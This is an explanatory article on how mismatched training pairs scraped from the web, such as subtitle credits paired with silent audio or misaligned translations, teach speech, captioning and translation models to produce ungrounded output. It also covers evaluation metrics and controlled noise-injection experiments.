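# How mismatched web data teaches models to produce output their input does not support

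## What is a mismatched pair, and what makes an output ungrounded?

Speech recognisers, image captioners, translators and summarisers are computer models that write a text from an input. They learn from pairs, each of which joins an input (a recording, an image, a document, a table of figures) to a target text that the model should learn to write for that input. The largest collections hold many millions of pairs, far more than anyone could pay people to write, so their builders scrape them from the web and check almost none by hand. Many of the scraped texts do not match their inputs, and a model trained on them learns to write content that its input does not support.

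A mismatched pair is a training pair whose target text contains something that nobody could work out from the input. Subtitled films can produce such pairs. Under Netflix's *Timed Text Style Guide*, translators put their own credit in the last entry of the subtitle file, and it appears over the copyright card for up to five seconds after the programme has ended. Suppose somebody cuts a film's soundtrack and subtitle file into short stretches to train a speech recogniser. The last stretch of sound may be silent, but its target text is "Subtitle translation by" and a name, which no listener could get from the silence. Healy reports in *The Sound of Silence* that users of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, have found it writing credits of this sort over silent audio in Arabic and German.

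### Support is not the same as truth

Systems of this kind are conditional models. Given an input x, a conditional model assigns a probability to every possible text y, and it does so one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Every factor depends on the input and on the words already in place, but those words alone can make a particular next word likely. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the word "fork" is likely whether or not the picture shows one. The language prior is the part of the model's behaviour that comes from the words alone, meaning the probabilities it would give to texts if it had no input. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) show a captioner writing "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture with no fork. They had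 trained one model to name objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone. The picture model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model's top prediction was fork.

An output is grounded if its input supports it. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu et al., 2022) applies this test to each span, so one unsupported phrase makes the whole output unfaithful, or ungrounded. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) uses the same test, and allows paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source. The test only makes sense where the input should contain everything the output needs, so it doesn't suit a model that writes stories, which is supposed to invent.

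Whether an output is grounded does not depend on whether it is true. A photograph of a pebble beach may carry the caption "Brighton, last August", and the photographer may well have been there then, but the pebbles don't show the town or the month. (If the pier were in the frame, it would support "Brighton", at least for someone who recognizes the pier.) Maynez and colleagues give an example from news. An article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London never mentions the year of the election. The journalist's one-sentence summary and one of the models' summaries both gave the year as 2016, which was correct but ungrounded. Such correct additions are rare among models, though. When raters checked the models' additions against outside sources such as Wikipedia, they found that over 90% were false.

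Researchers usually split ungrounded output into two types. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call it intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if the input neither supports nor contradicts it. Their translation example starts from a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic because it contradicts the source, while "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic because it adds a mood and a companion. Maynez and colleagues use the same two terms but count an error as intrinsic when the model has assembled it from material in the source. One of their models turned Sadiq Khan, whom the article names as a candidate, into a "former London mayor". They class that as intrinsic, although the article neither supports nor contradicts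 it. Rates of the two types from different studies are therefore not always comparable. The translator's credit over silence is extrinsic under either definition.

Researchers commonly call this hallucination, meaning fluent text that the input does not support. The word has also spread outside this field. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination (2025)* opens with the example of a model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is fine when judged against the world but ungrounded when judged against the passage, and only the second judgement matters for a conditional model.

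### How scraping produces pairs

Speech training data starts as online audio and video with a transcript or subtitle file. The file gives the time at which each line of text appears, so a program can cut the sound into windows and pair each window with the lines that fall inside it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, built Whisper's training set this way with 30-second windows. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, set out to build an open counterpart, starting from 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts.

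For images, the collector takes the alt text from a web page's code. Alt text is meant for people and programs that cannot see the image. Some site owners use it to describe the picture, but others write it for search engines, paste in a product name, or leave whatever the publishing software put there.

Pairs of translated sentences take more matching to collect. CCAligned, one large collection, starts with web pages whose addresses are identical except for a language code, then matches sentences between the two pages by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. WikiMatrix draws on Wikipedia, where articles on the same subject in two languages are often not translations of each other, and pairs sentences whose vectors are close together.

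Narrated videos can be paired with text from their subtitles. In *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) searched YouTube for "how to" followed by each of about 23,600 practical tasks. They kept 1.22 million videos with English subtitles and paired each subtitle line with the part of the video during which it appears. This gave them 136 million clips, averaging four seconds each.

In each case, a rule pairs a text with an input because the two are close together: on the same page, in the same second, at matching web addresses, or at nearby points in a vector space. This closeness is decent evidence that the two are connected, but much weaker evidence that the text contains only what the input shows, since whoever wrote the text was usually doing something other than describing the input. Ji and colleagues regard this gap between source and target as the main way data causes hallucination.

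### Kinds of mismatch

Some mismatched pairs include a text that belongs with something else. In *Quality at a Glance*, an audit of web-crawled language data, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) found the English phrase "organic peanut butter" paired with a run of broken characters labelled as Kurdish. Such errors are easy to spot. Pairs that look like translations but state different facts are harder to catch. An English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands, and "24 March 2018" was paired with the Portuguese for 14 November 2018. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that pairs like these may encourage a model to invent facts that look like translations.

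Boilerplate is text that recurs over many different inputs. The translator's credit is a common example because Netflix requires it for all subtitle creation work. Requests to subscribe to the channel are another, which Miech and colleagues list among the typical mismatches in their narrated videos. Boilerplate gives a model more to learn than one-off junk does because it repeats, often over similar inputs such as silence or closing music.

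Text can also be paired with the wrong moment in a recording. A cook says "now add the eggs" while still looking for the bowl, and the clip shows a cupboard. HowTo100M takes the start and end of each line from the speech, but *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (2022) points out that people often mention something before or after they show it. Subtitles for speech can also be out of sync, so that each line is paired with the audio of the line next to it. In these cases the text and the recording are both fine, but they are paired incorrectly.

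A training text can also include true details that the input does not show, like the town in the beach photograph. Transcripts, for example, often name the speaker. Radford and colleagues noticed during development that Whisper wrote plausible names for speakers and almost always got them wrong, because the names were in the training transcripts but hardly ever recoverable from 30 seconds of sound. So even when the training text is true, a model can learn from it to name new speakers by guessing.

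A good share of the "human" text on the web was generated by machines and contains their mistakes. Ngo and colleagues found that many transcripts were the output of older speech recognisers, identifiable by text all in one case or by repeated lines, which misalign the text with the audio. Developers of image models have also used machine-written text on purpose. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, note that several such models were trained on descriptions and instructions written by a text-only language model, and that these tend to be longer and richer than human ones and may contain details that are not in the picture.

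The last kind depends on the reader, because a pair can be well matched for a person and mismatched for the model that trains on it. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels for 500 photographs and found objects that the original annotators had missed, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a thin stripe of carrot in a coleslaw. The photograph supports a caption that mentions the carrot, but a model that shrinks the photograph before processing it may lose the stripe. If it does, the pair is mismatched for that model. Cutting the input has a similar effect. If a presenter introduces a guest by name in the first minute of a recording, the full recording supports the name, but a clip of the tenth minute alone does not.

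Partial transcripts are a different fault, though they often turn up in the same collections. They leave out speech that the audio contains, which teaches a model to omit speech rather than invent it. *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026), which describes a collection of children's speech, separates the two faults by running a speech recogniser over each clip and comparing its output with the transcript. Words found only in the recogniser's output suggest that the transcript is missing speech, while words found only in the transcript suggest that nobody said them. The paper drops a clip if either count exceeds a quarter of the transcript's length.

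### How common mismatch is

The most direct evidence comes from Kreutzer and colleagues, who recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language portions of five public datasets. Three of the datasets consist of translated sentence pairs, and the volunteers marked each pair as correct, a wrong translation between the right languages, in the wrong language, or not language at all.

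| Dataset | Languages checked | Correct (every language counts equally) | Wrong translation (same) | Correct (weighted by size) | Wrong translation (same) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 19% | 83% | 15% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 51% | 47% |

In CCAligned, 31% of the pairs, counting every language equally, also contained something that was not language. The pairs in WikiMatrix were mostly real sentences about different facts, which fits its origin in articles that were not translations of each other.

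These figures are rough. The audit leaned towards the smallest languages in each collection, which tend to be the worst, so English–German pairs are probably much cleaner than the averages suggest. Some volunteers did not speak the language they were judging; on a CCAligned subset, their verdicts of good or bad agreed with those of proficient speakers 79% of the time. Volunteers were also told to forgive translation mistakes if the overall meaning came across, which may have made the data look better than it is. ParaCrawl did much better than the other collections, which suggests that the collection method matters a lot, although ParaCrawl's languages were also mainly European.

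Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether these counts were related to translation quality. For 21 languages, they compared the audit with the scores of a translation model trained on this sort of data. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct pairs, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct pairs. The sample is small and the scores measure translation quality in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage was hallucination.

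For narrated video, Miech and colleagues checked 400 random pairs by hand and found that in 51% of them, at least one object or action mentioned in the line was visible in the clip. That standard is lenient, since a single match is enough. They had also picked favourable material, because people who make instructional videos mean to talk about what is on the screen. An audit that required every word to have support in the picture would find far fewer matched pairs. Even journalists' own summaries often fail a standard that strict. Maynez and colleagues found that about three quarters of those they checked contained something the article did not support.

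### What the measures count

Speech research relies on the word error rate, or WER. A program finds the smallest set of edits that turns the model's transcript into the reference transcript, and divides their number by the length of the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

If a speaker says "turn left here" and the model writes "please turn left here and subscribe to my channel", the six insertions against three reference words give a WER of 200%. Character error rate, or CER, is the same calculation over characters, which suits languages written without spaces between words. Both rates combine mishearing and invention, though invention shows up mainly as insertions. Both also count differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising details such as spacing and contractions cut the WER by up to half on some test sets.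 Neither rate can be calculated for pure silence, because the reference has no words and the divisor is zero, so tests on silence have to measure something else, such as how often the model writes anything.

Error rates can also help check training data, as in the children's speech collection. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) describes recordings of people reading a known text, in which some readers paraphrased or added remarks. The researchers trained a recogniser on half of each recording, ran it on the other half, and removed samples with a CER above 10%, about 1.7% of the total. A high rate does not prove that the reader departed from the text, because the recogniser may have learned from bad samples.

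For image captions the oldest common measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It covers 80 types of everyday object from MSCOCO, a collection of labelled photographs. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, using a list of synonyms, and checks them against the objects that human annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions. The measure has two versions:

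CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

One captioner described a woman "talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. One of the three objects mentioned was wrong, so the caption's CHAIRᵢ was 0.33 and its CHAIRₛ was 1.

CHAIR is still in use; *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports it for captions of up to 512 tokens. Its weakness is that scores are sensitive to caption length. Li, Du and colleagues gave five models two instructions with much the same meaning, one asking for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". LLaVA's CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's rose from 25.4% to 76.8%, while its average caption grew from 36 words to 99. Scores are therefore comparable only under the same prompt, and a model can improve its score by writing less. For this reason,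 *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. CHAIR also checks for only 80 objects, so a caption that names none of them, such as "Brighton, last August", would get a perfect score.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative to checking captions. The tester asks the model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from an "adversarial" list of objects that usually appear with what is in the picture, such as a laptop when there is only a keyboard and mouse. The adversarial questions most strongly test whether the model relies on its language prior. Caption length doesn't affect POPE results, but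 POPE measures which objects a model will confirm when asked, which is not quite the same as which objects it will mention unprompted.

POPE takes its answers from MSCOCO, and some of them are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable. Among the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were debatable. After they corrected the labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 on average dropped to tenth. Many models already answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, so small differences in POPE scores mean little. Researchers still report these scores, as in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

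Human judgement is the standard for summaries, because an unsupported phrase can be about anything and no word list would cover it. Maynez and colleagues trained their raters in two pilot rounds, then had three of them compare each of 2,500 summaries with its article. The raters marked every unsupported span and its type, under strict instructions to ignore the summary's quality in other respects. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, which keeps the figures low. The usual automatic scores, which reward word overlap with a reference summary, had a correlation below 0.2 with the human verdicts. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached 0.43.

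Human raters also have trouble agreeing. In the pilot for *FEQA* (2020), an automatic check on summaries, crowd workers often disagreed about sentences that were too garbled to have a clear meaning. The researchers therefore split the judgement into steps. Workers first decided whether the sentence made sense, then whether it was grammatical, and then whether the source supported it. If the source did not support it, they marked whether the content was absent from the source or contradicted it.

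## Why does standard training make a model reproduce text its input does not support?

Developers train a conditional model by showing it pairs and raising the probability it gives to each target text. The usual score for this is the log loss. For one pair it is −log q(y | x), where q(y | x) is the model's probability for target text y given input x, and training lowers the average over all the pairs:

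L(q) = average of −log q(y | x)

If the model assigns the target text a probability of 1, that text adds nothing to the loss, and if it assigns a probability of 0, the loss is infinite. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text follows from the input, so it scores a translator's credit paired with silent audio the same way as an accurate transcript of speech.

### The loss is lowest when the model copies the data's proportions

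Let p(y | x) be the share of pairs with input x whose target text is y. The average loss for that input splits into two sums over all possible texts:

−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the data. It measures how much the texts for this input vary, and training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best possible model therefore gives every text exactly the probability it has in the data.

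Suppose that 70% of the pairs for some kind of clip have the right transcript and 30% have a request to subscribe instead. A model that gives these texts probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives them 90% and 10% would write the right transcript more often, but its loss is higher, at 0.76. A model that gives the request a probability of zero has an infinite loss.

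Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use this argument to explain why models trained on log loss reproduce invalid texts along with valid ones. To show what happens when a model is too simple to fit both, they fitted a single bell curve to data with a main cluster around zero and an unwanted cluster to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss peaked between the clusters, where there was hardly any data.

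Real models come fairly close to the data's proportions. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) picked ten words in the target language and replaced each with one of two substitutes at a set rate throughout the training data. When they sampled translations from the trained model, the substitutes appeared at close to that rate. The match was weaker for whole sentences, because the model gave some probability to near-variants of texts in the data.

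### The share of mismatched pairs depends on the input

The data for any input is a mixture of matched and mismatched pairs:

p(y | x) = (1 − e(x)) · p_matched(y | x) + e(x) · p_mismatched(y | x)

Here e(x) is the share of mismatched pairs among those with input x or inputs the model cannot distinguish from x. Given x, a model with the lowest possible loss produces mismatched text at the rate e(x), which can be far from the average for the whole collection. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 audio segments, 1,000 are silent. If 2,000 segments are paired with mismatched text, including 400 of the silent ones, the mismatch rate is 2% overall, but 1.6% for segments with sound and 40% for silent ones.

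Ungrounded output is most common where e(x) is high and the input contains little information about the text. When speech is clear, the audio determines nearly every word, so the transcripts in matched pairs are nearly identical and an occasional mismatched transcript has little effect. When a segment is silent, nothing in the audio shows whether its transcript is blank or a credit, so the model's best prediction is the same mixture of the two for every silent segment.

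The words a model has already written also change the odds that it will produce unsupported text. Suppose that 2% of the pairs for some input are mismatched, and that a certain first word opens 30% of the mismatched texts but only 0.1% of the matched ones. After that word, the chance that the text is a mismatched one rises from 2% to 86%, so the model will usually continue as the mismatched texts do. Ott and colleagues saw this in an English–French translator. In the two collections they used, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were largely copies of the source sentence. The translator gave a low probability to starting a copy, in line with the rate in the data, but after about three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying.

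### A thousand silent segments

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 silent segments that the model cannot tell apart. Of these, 600 have a blank transcript, 150 have "thanks for watching", and 250 each have a unique line.

| Target text | Pairs | Share | Pairs after keeping one blank in ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 600 | 60% | 60 | 13% |
| "Thanks for watching" | 150 | 15% | 150 | 33% |
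| 250 different lines | 250 | 25% (0.1% each) | 250 | 54% (0.2% each) |

Many systems use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. With all 1,000 pairs in the training set, stopping is the most likely first step, at 60%, so the model correctly writes nothing. A system that samples from the probabilities would instead write something 40% of the time.

Now suppose the developers think that 600 blank transcripts are a waste of training time and keep only one in ten. Of the 460 pairs that remain, 150 (33%) have "Thanks for watching" and 60 (13%) are blank. Greedy decoding now outputs "Thanks for watching" for every silent segment, even though the developers added no bad pairs. The same happens whenever they keep fewer than one in four of the blank transcripts.

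Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only some of the segments without speech, including them "with sub-sampled probability". The effect depends on how developers choose which segments to drop. If they choose by the audio alone, the proportion of silent segments with mismatched text stays the same. If they drop segments with blank transcripts, they remove correct examples and keep the mismatched ones.

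The 250 different lines make up more than half of the thinned data, but none of them can be the most likely output. This assumes that they don't share an opening, because greedy decoding picks one token at a time. If 160 of them began with "I", the model would begin with "I" too. In general, then, scattered errors should tend to average out under greedy decoding, while repeated boilerplate can become the most likely output.

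### Does scattered noise really average out?

Research on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, largely supports this. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using data with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified over 90% of a clean test set correctly. They suggest that within each training batch, the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up.

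They also made the errors less random by gradually shifting the noise towards particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one, and fell when one wrong label became about as common. We would expect this from the silent segments.

Accuracy counts only the top choice, though, so it can be high even when a network has learned the noise. With 100 random labels per clean one, about 11% of the labels on images of a "7" are 7, and each other digit makes up about 10%. A network that fits those proportions is nearly always right if it picks the most likely digit, but wrong about 89% of the time if it samples. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks also needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

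In another of their experiments, the randomly labelled images were pure static instead of photographs. Accuracy on real photographs did not drop, however many static images they added. A network can easily tell static from a photograph, so the bad labels affected only its answers for static, and the test contained no static. But people do give speech recognisers silence, so bad labels on silent audio matter for them.

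Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, work out how many labels can be wrong before a classifier fails. If errors fall evenly on all the wrong labels, the best classifier for c labels keeps working until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten labels. If the errors for each class all go to one wrong label, the limit is 50%. They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, using CleanLab, a program that removes suspect labels before training. With 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 82% when the errors for each class were spread over five others and 22% when they all went to one.

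They mainly argue that both limits assume errors are equally likely for every input within a class. When they concentrated the errors on certain inputs in an artificial dataset, accuracy fell noticeably with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Most labels in a region can be wrong even when the overall error rate is low, as with e(x). Rolnick and colleagues let the noise depend on the digit but never on the particular image, so we can learn little from their results about errors that cluster on certain inputs, as credits do over silence.

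Text also differs from labels because one input can have many right outputs. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a sentence with 20 equally good translations, in a training set where some share of the targets has been replaced with one of 10 bad texts. A bad text becomes the most likely output only if that share exceeds one third. A scientific abstract could be written in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so a share of one in a trillion is far more than enough. Each good abstract is so improbable that any repeated text is more likely, even in a perfectly trained model.

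This matters most for methods that search for the single most likely text. Sampling would produce the bad abstract once in a trillion attempts, but it reproduces more of the scattered noise. If one word in ten has a random spelling mistake, a sampled 100-word story contains about ten mistakes, while the most likely story contains none. Practical systems often use beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. When Ott and colleagues widened the beam from 1 to 20, the share of English–French outputs that were copies rose from 2.6% to 3.5%, further above the rate in the training data.

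### When the writer knew something the model cannot see

A transcriber who writes a speaker's name may have read it in the programme notes. The model has only the sound. Call the missing information θ. Then the best prediction averages over everything that θ might be:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | x)

The model therefore guesses a plausible name, giving more probability to names that better fit the voice, language and subject. The probability it gives to leaving the name out matches how often transcribers left it out.

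Radford and colleagues explain Whisper's invented speaker names this way. Greedy decoding can produce a name, even though names vary between speakers, because many transcripts share the same format. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 similar clips have a transcript that opens with a bracket and a name, and that the most common name appears 12 times. The bracket is the most likely first token, so the model writes it. After the bracket, it writes the most common name, which is right for 2% of the labelled clips.

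To stop Whisper from outputting speakers' names, Radford and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it (trained it further) on transcripts without speaker labels. Imitating these transcripts means leaving the labels out, so the model stopped guessing names, even though it had learned nothing new about who was speaking.

News headlines have the same problem. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news texts with their headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One text reported that Microsoft was unveiling its first new operating system in five years, and the headline added that businesses could get it on Thursday. A model that learns to predict "Thursday" here will also put days into other headlines. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest. Some extra loss is unavoidable, since a model with no clue to the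 day has at best a one in seven chance of guessing it. Filippova (2020) notes in *Controlled Hallucinations* that a model without the input may even predict unsupported words better than a model with it. If a table lists a person's profession but not their nationality, a model that reads the table gives more probability to "writer" as the next word, which leaves less for the "french" in "french writer".

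Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, only some of which it could already answer. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half the time each. The model learned this split as a default for questions it couldn't answer. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C.

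They then changed the default by labelling unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know". The model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model, trained on just as many "I don't know" labels but assigned regardless of familiarity, gave the reply at the same rate for familiar and unfamiliar questions. So a model can learn to hold back, as long as its training pairs examples of holding back with the inputs that call for it.

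### When the model treats its own guess as evidence

A model's guess can also mislead it later. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert chose and what was inside, but not that the expert knew where the prize was. The model does well as a predictor, because it gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has chosen, predicts a prize with certainty.

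Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random, as its probabilities suggest, and again predicts a prize with certainty, because in the records every choice led to one. The right prediction is one half. In the notation of causal inference, where do(a) means that the choice a came from outside the usual process:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

Unlike the expert's choice, the model's own choice carries no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. They also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the model imitated an expert who usually played the best one. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three. Three runs are only an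 illustration, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

They apply the argument to language models, whose training text reflects the intentions and knowledge of its writers. The two probabilities are close when the input reveals most of what the writer knew, but can be far apart when the input is uninformative or ambiguous, as silence is.

For a single fixed input, the self-delusion does not raise the rate of ungrounded text, because sampling token by token from p(y | x) still produces each text at its rate in the data. It becomes a problem when new input arrives after the model has guessed. Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows, and Radford and colleagues trained it partly with the transcript of the preceding audio as context. Names in those training transcripts came from people who may have known them, and when Whisper is in use it has no way to discount a name it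 invented in an earlier window.

Ortega and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind does not solve this. The model would need to make its own choices during training and then see what an expert with the missing information would have done. Scraped data can't provide that because it contains only what the writers wrote. They add that if a model's output ends up in its later training data, training on it reinforces the model's mistakes. The machine-made transcripts on the web may be one way this happens.

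### Errors that clean data would leave

Removing every mismatched pair would make e(x) zero, but trained models would still make mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on the errors of a language model whose training data contains none. They define errors as plausible falsehoods, and compare writing with an easier task, which is to say whether a given text is valid. Any language model can do this task if one counts a text as valid when its probability is above a threshold. In the simplest case, with no prompt:

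error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the texts are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid texts and possible errors, so |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the data. Log loss tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

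If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, for example, the model cannot distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, so it must sometimes write a false one. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many others the data missed altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we would expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

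Some models, such as one that always answers "I don't know", never make such errors, but they fit the data badly, so their log loss is high. The objective that makes a model copy mismatched pairs therefore also makes it guess after training on clean pairs. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training data ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate cause and expect them to push the error rate above their lower bound.

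Their result does not apply directly to conditional models. A clear recording contains the words that the transcript needs, so a recogniser has less need of arbitrary facts, except where the writer added something like a name. The meaning of "error" also differs. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the training documents, and has no other notion of truth. By that definition, "thanks for watching" is a fact in any collection that contains it, but a transcript with those words is ungrounded if the recording is silent, however often such transcripts occur.

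Kalai and colleagues also explain why guessing persists through the later stages of training, in which developers try to reduce it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Word error rate has the same flaw when a word is hard to make out. Omitting the word counts as one error, a wrong guess also counts as one, and a right guess counts as none. Guessing is worse than outputting nothing only when nobody spoke.

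Models can also go wrong when the input does contain the answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models said to walk, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute these errors to frequent associations in the training text, such as between short distances and walking. Their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidate answers, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The test results are more persuasive. In a second set of questions, the models had to choose between two similar scientists using one decisive fact, and they often chose wrongly even when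 they could answer a separate question about that fact.

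## What happens when mismatched pairs are added on purpose?

It is hard to tell how mismatched pairs in scraped data affect a model, because nobody knows exactly which pairs are mismatched. Several groups have therefore added mismatched pairs to cleaner data and compared the resulting model with one trained without them. Later work builds mostly on a translation experiment in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021).

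### Four arrangements of bad pairs

The researchers started with 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from translated talks. To these they added about 21,000 invalid pairs, some 12% of the total, drawn from WMT, a larger collection of parliamentary, news and web text. They trained one small model (42 million parameters) on the clean pairs and one on each of four arrangements of the bad ones:

- **All different:** 21,000 German sentences, each with its own unrelated English sentence.
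- **Shared targets:** 21,000 German sentences that share just 21 English ones, so each English sentence appears 1,000 times.
- **Shared sources:** 21 German sentences, each appearing 1,000 times with a different unrelated English sentence every time.
- **Fixed pairs:** 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

A subtitle credit that appears over many kinds of closing music is an example of shared targets. Silent clips paired with assorted stray lines are closer to shared sources, because silence sounds much the same everywhere.

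The researchers had each model translate 21 German probe sentences from the bad set and checked the output by hand for hallucinations, including loops that repeat the same phrase. Only the models with shared sources and fixed pairs had these sentences in their training data, always with wrong translations. The researchers also calculated BLEU scores on both the probes and an ordinary test set of talks. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a correct reference.

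| Bad pairs added | Probes hallucinated | Exact copies of a training target | Looping output | BLEU on probes | BLEU on test talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |
| All different | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 12.9 | 33.8 |
| Shared targets | 42.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 12.8 | 33.3 |
| Shared sources | not scored | 0% | 76.2% | 0.6 | 34.0 |
| Fixed pairs | not scored | all 21 | not scored | 0.4 | 33.9 |

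One probe sentence means roughly "that is an unpleasant situation, which we want to avoid in future". The clean model translated it well. The model with shared targets wrote that a football player had never experienced a victory like this. The model with shared sources began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then kept repeating itself.

We would expect most of this from models that copy the proportions in their data. With shared sources, each probe has 1,000 equally common targets and the German doesn't help predict which one will follow, so the model relies on its language prior and strings common words together. With shared targets, each of the 21 English sentences makes up about 5% of the bad pairs, which is enough to make a whole sentence a likely output. Raunak and colleagues suggest instead that each arrangement strains the parts of the network that read the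 source and write the translation differently, but they did not test this.

All four noisy models scored within 0.4 BLEU of the clean one on the test set. The model with shared sources scored highest, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked it, even though it looped on 16 of the 21 probes. The scores probably changed so little because the mismatch rate e(x) depends on the input. The test set consisted of talks, and the talks in the training data had kept their proper translations, while almost all the WMT sentences had wrong ones.

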